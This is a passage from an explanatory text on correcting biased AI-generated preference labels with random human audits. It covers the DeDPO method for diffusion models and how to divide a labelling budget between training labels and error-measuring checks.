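The same idea can correct the training data's effect on a model as well as an average score. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, apply it to image generators. People label a random subset of the pairs and an AI model labels all of them. Their method, DeDPO, then minimises

loss = mean loss on all pairs with AI labels + mean of (loss with human label − loss with AI label) on the human-labelled pairs

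This has the same form as prediction-powered inference, with losses in place of scores. On average, it equals the loss we would get if humans labelled every pair, however bad the AI labels are.

It amounts to changing the labels that the model trains on. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label a, a number from 0 to 1. For a pair with a human label h, the target becomes

a + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs)·(h − a)

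Suppose people have labelled a random quarter of the data, so the multiplier is 4. On one kind of pair, the AI always gives 0.8 while people are evenly split. The target for an unlabelled pair is 0.8. The target for a labelled pair is 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 when the person agrees with the AI and 0.8 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.4 when the person doesn't, and these average −0.4. The average over all such pairs is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, which matches the even split among people.

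The main experiment used 5,000 pairs of images and tested two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table gives the results on PickScore, a reward model for images.

| Labels | Version 1.5 | XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Simply mixing in the AI labels had almost no effect, but with DeDPO's correction the result matched full human labelling. PickScore had also selected the 5,000 pairs, which could have inflated the result, but DeDPO still beat simple mixing with an unfiltered sample. About 20 people then compared images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO to simple mixing 54% of the time and full human labelling to DeDPO 54% of the time, so DeDPO came close to full human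 labelling but did not quite equal it. On another dataset, where the AI agreed with people on 93% of pairs instead of 83%, there was less bias to remove and the gains were smaller.

DeDPO helped least when the model being trained supplied its own pseudo-labels. A labeller that has learned from the human labels tends to agree with them, so h − a shrinks towards zero on the human-labelled pairs even if the labeller is still wrong on others.

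The correction also depends on random selection. If people label only the doubtful pairs, as in routing, the method will measure the AI's mistakes on those pairs and apply the result to all pairs. The theory allows unequal chances of selection if the developer knows them and uses one over each chance as the multiplier. A pair the AI is confident about might have a 1% chance of getting a human label. Its multiplier would then be 100, so a single careless label could seriously distort the correction. If a rare topic gets no human labels, any correction for it has to come from what the model learns on other topics.

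### Splitting a label budget

Labels that are informative for training and labels that measure errors come out of the same budget, but an audit can be fairly small. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, 20,000 labels were as effective as 200,000. A random audit of 1,000 more labels would measure an error rate of around 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points and reduce the saving from a factor of 10 to 9.5. Also checking 300 cases in each of ten rare categories would reduce it to 8.3.

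How to divide the audit between doubtful and confident cases depends on what the developer wants to know. The table is for a large dataset with the same proportions and error rates as Jain and colleagues' sentences, where 15% of cases are doubtful. It shows how precisely 200 checks would measure the AI's overall error rate, after weighting.

| Checks on doubtful cases | Checks on confident cases | 95% margin of error |
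|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 10.0 points |
| 105 | 95 | 4.8 points |
| 48 | 152 | 4.1 points |
| 29 (their natural share) | 171 | 4.3 points |

The AI's error rate is five times as high on doubtful cases as on confident ones, but the best split checks doubtful cases at only about twice the rate. This is because the best checking rate rises roughly with the square root of the error rate. Three quarters of the checks still go to cases where the AI was confident, since a large group needs many checks even if its error rate is low.

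A developer won't know these error rates in advance, and an uncertainty score that misses confident errors will suggest a split like the one in the first row. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show this happening in a survey of approval of a presidential candidate. They trained the predictive model on little data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and choosing people to survey by those scores gave a less precise result than choosing them at random. Their remedy is to mix the two rules without changing the budget:

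chance of selection = (1 − m)·(chance under the uncertainty rule) + m·(chance under random selection)

They choose m to minimize the expected margin of error, using an estimate of where the model errs and allowing for the chance that this estimate is wrong. If the estimate is good enough and the dataset is large, the mixture does at least as well as either rule alone. The second row of the table is an even mixture of the rules in the first and last rows, and it removes most of the damage.

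The same labels can partly serve for both training and measurement. If the developer records each pair's chance of selection, the labels collected for training can also help to estimate the error rate of the AI labels. The developer can add audit labels to the training data once the measurement is finished, but can't then use them to test the model trained on them. The developer also needs a new audit when the policy has changed substantially. Ten audits of 1,000 labels each during training would add half as many labels as Asghari and colleagues used for training, and would reduce the tenfold saving to less than sevenfold.
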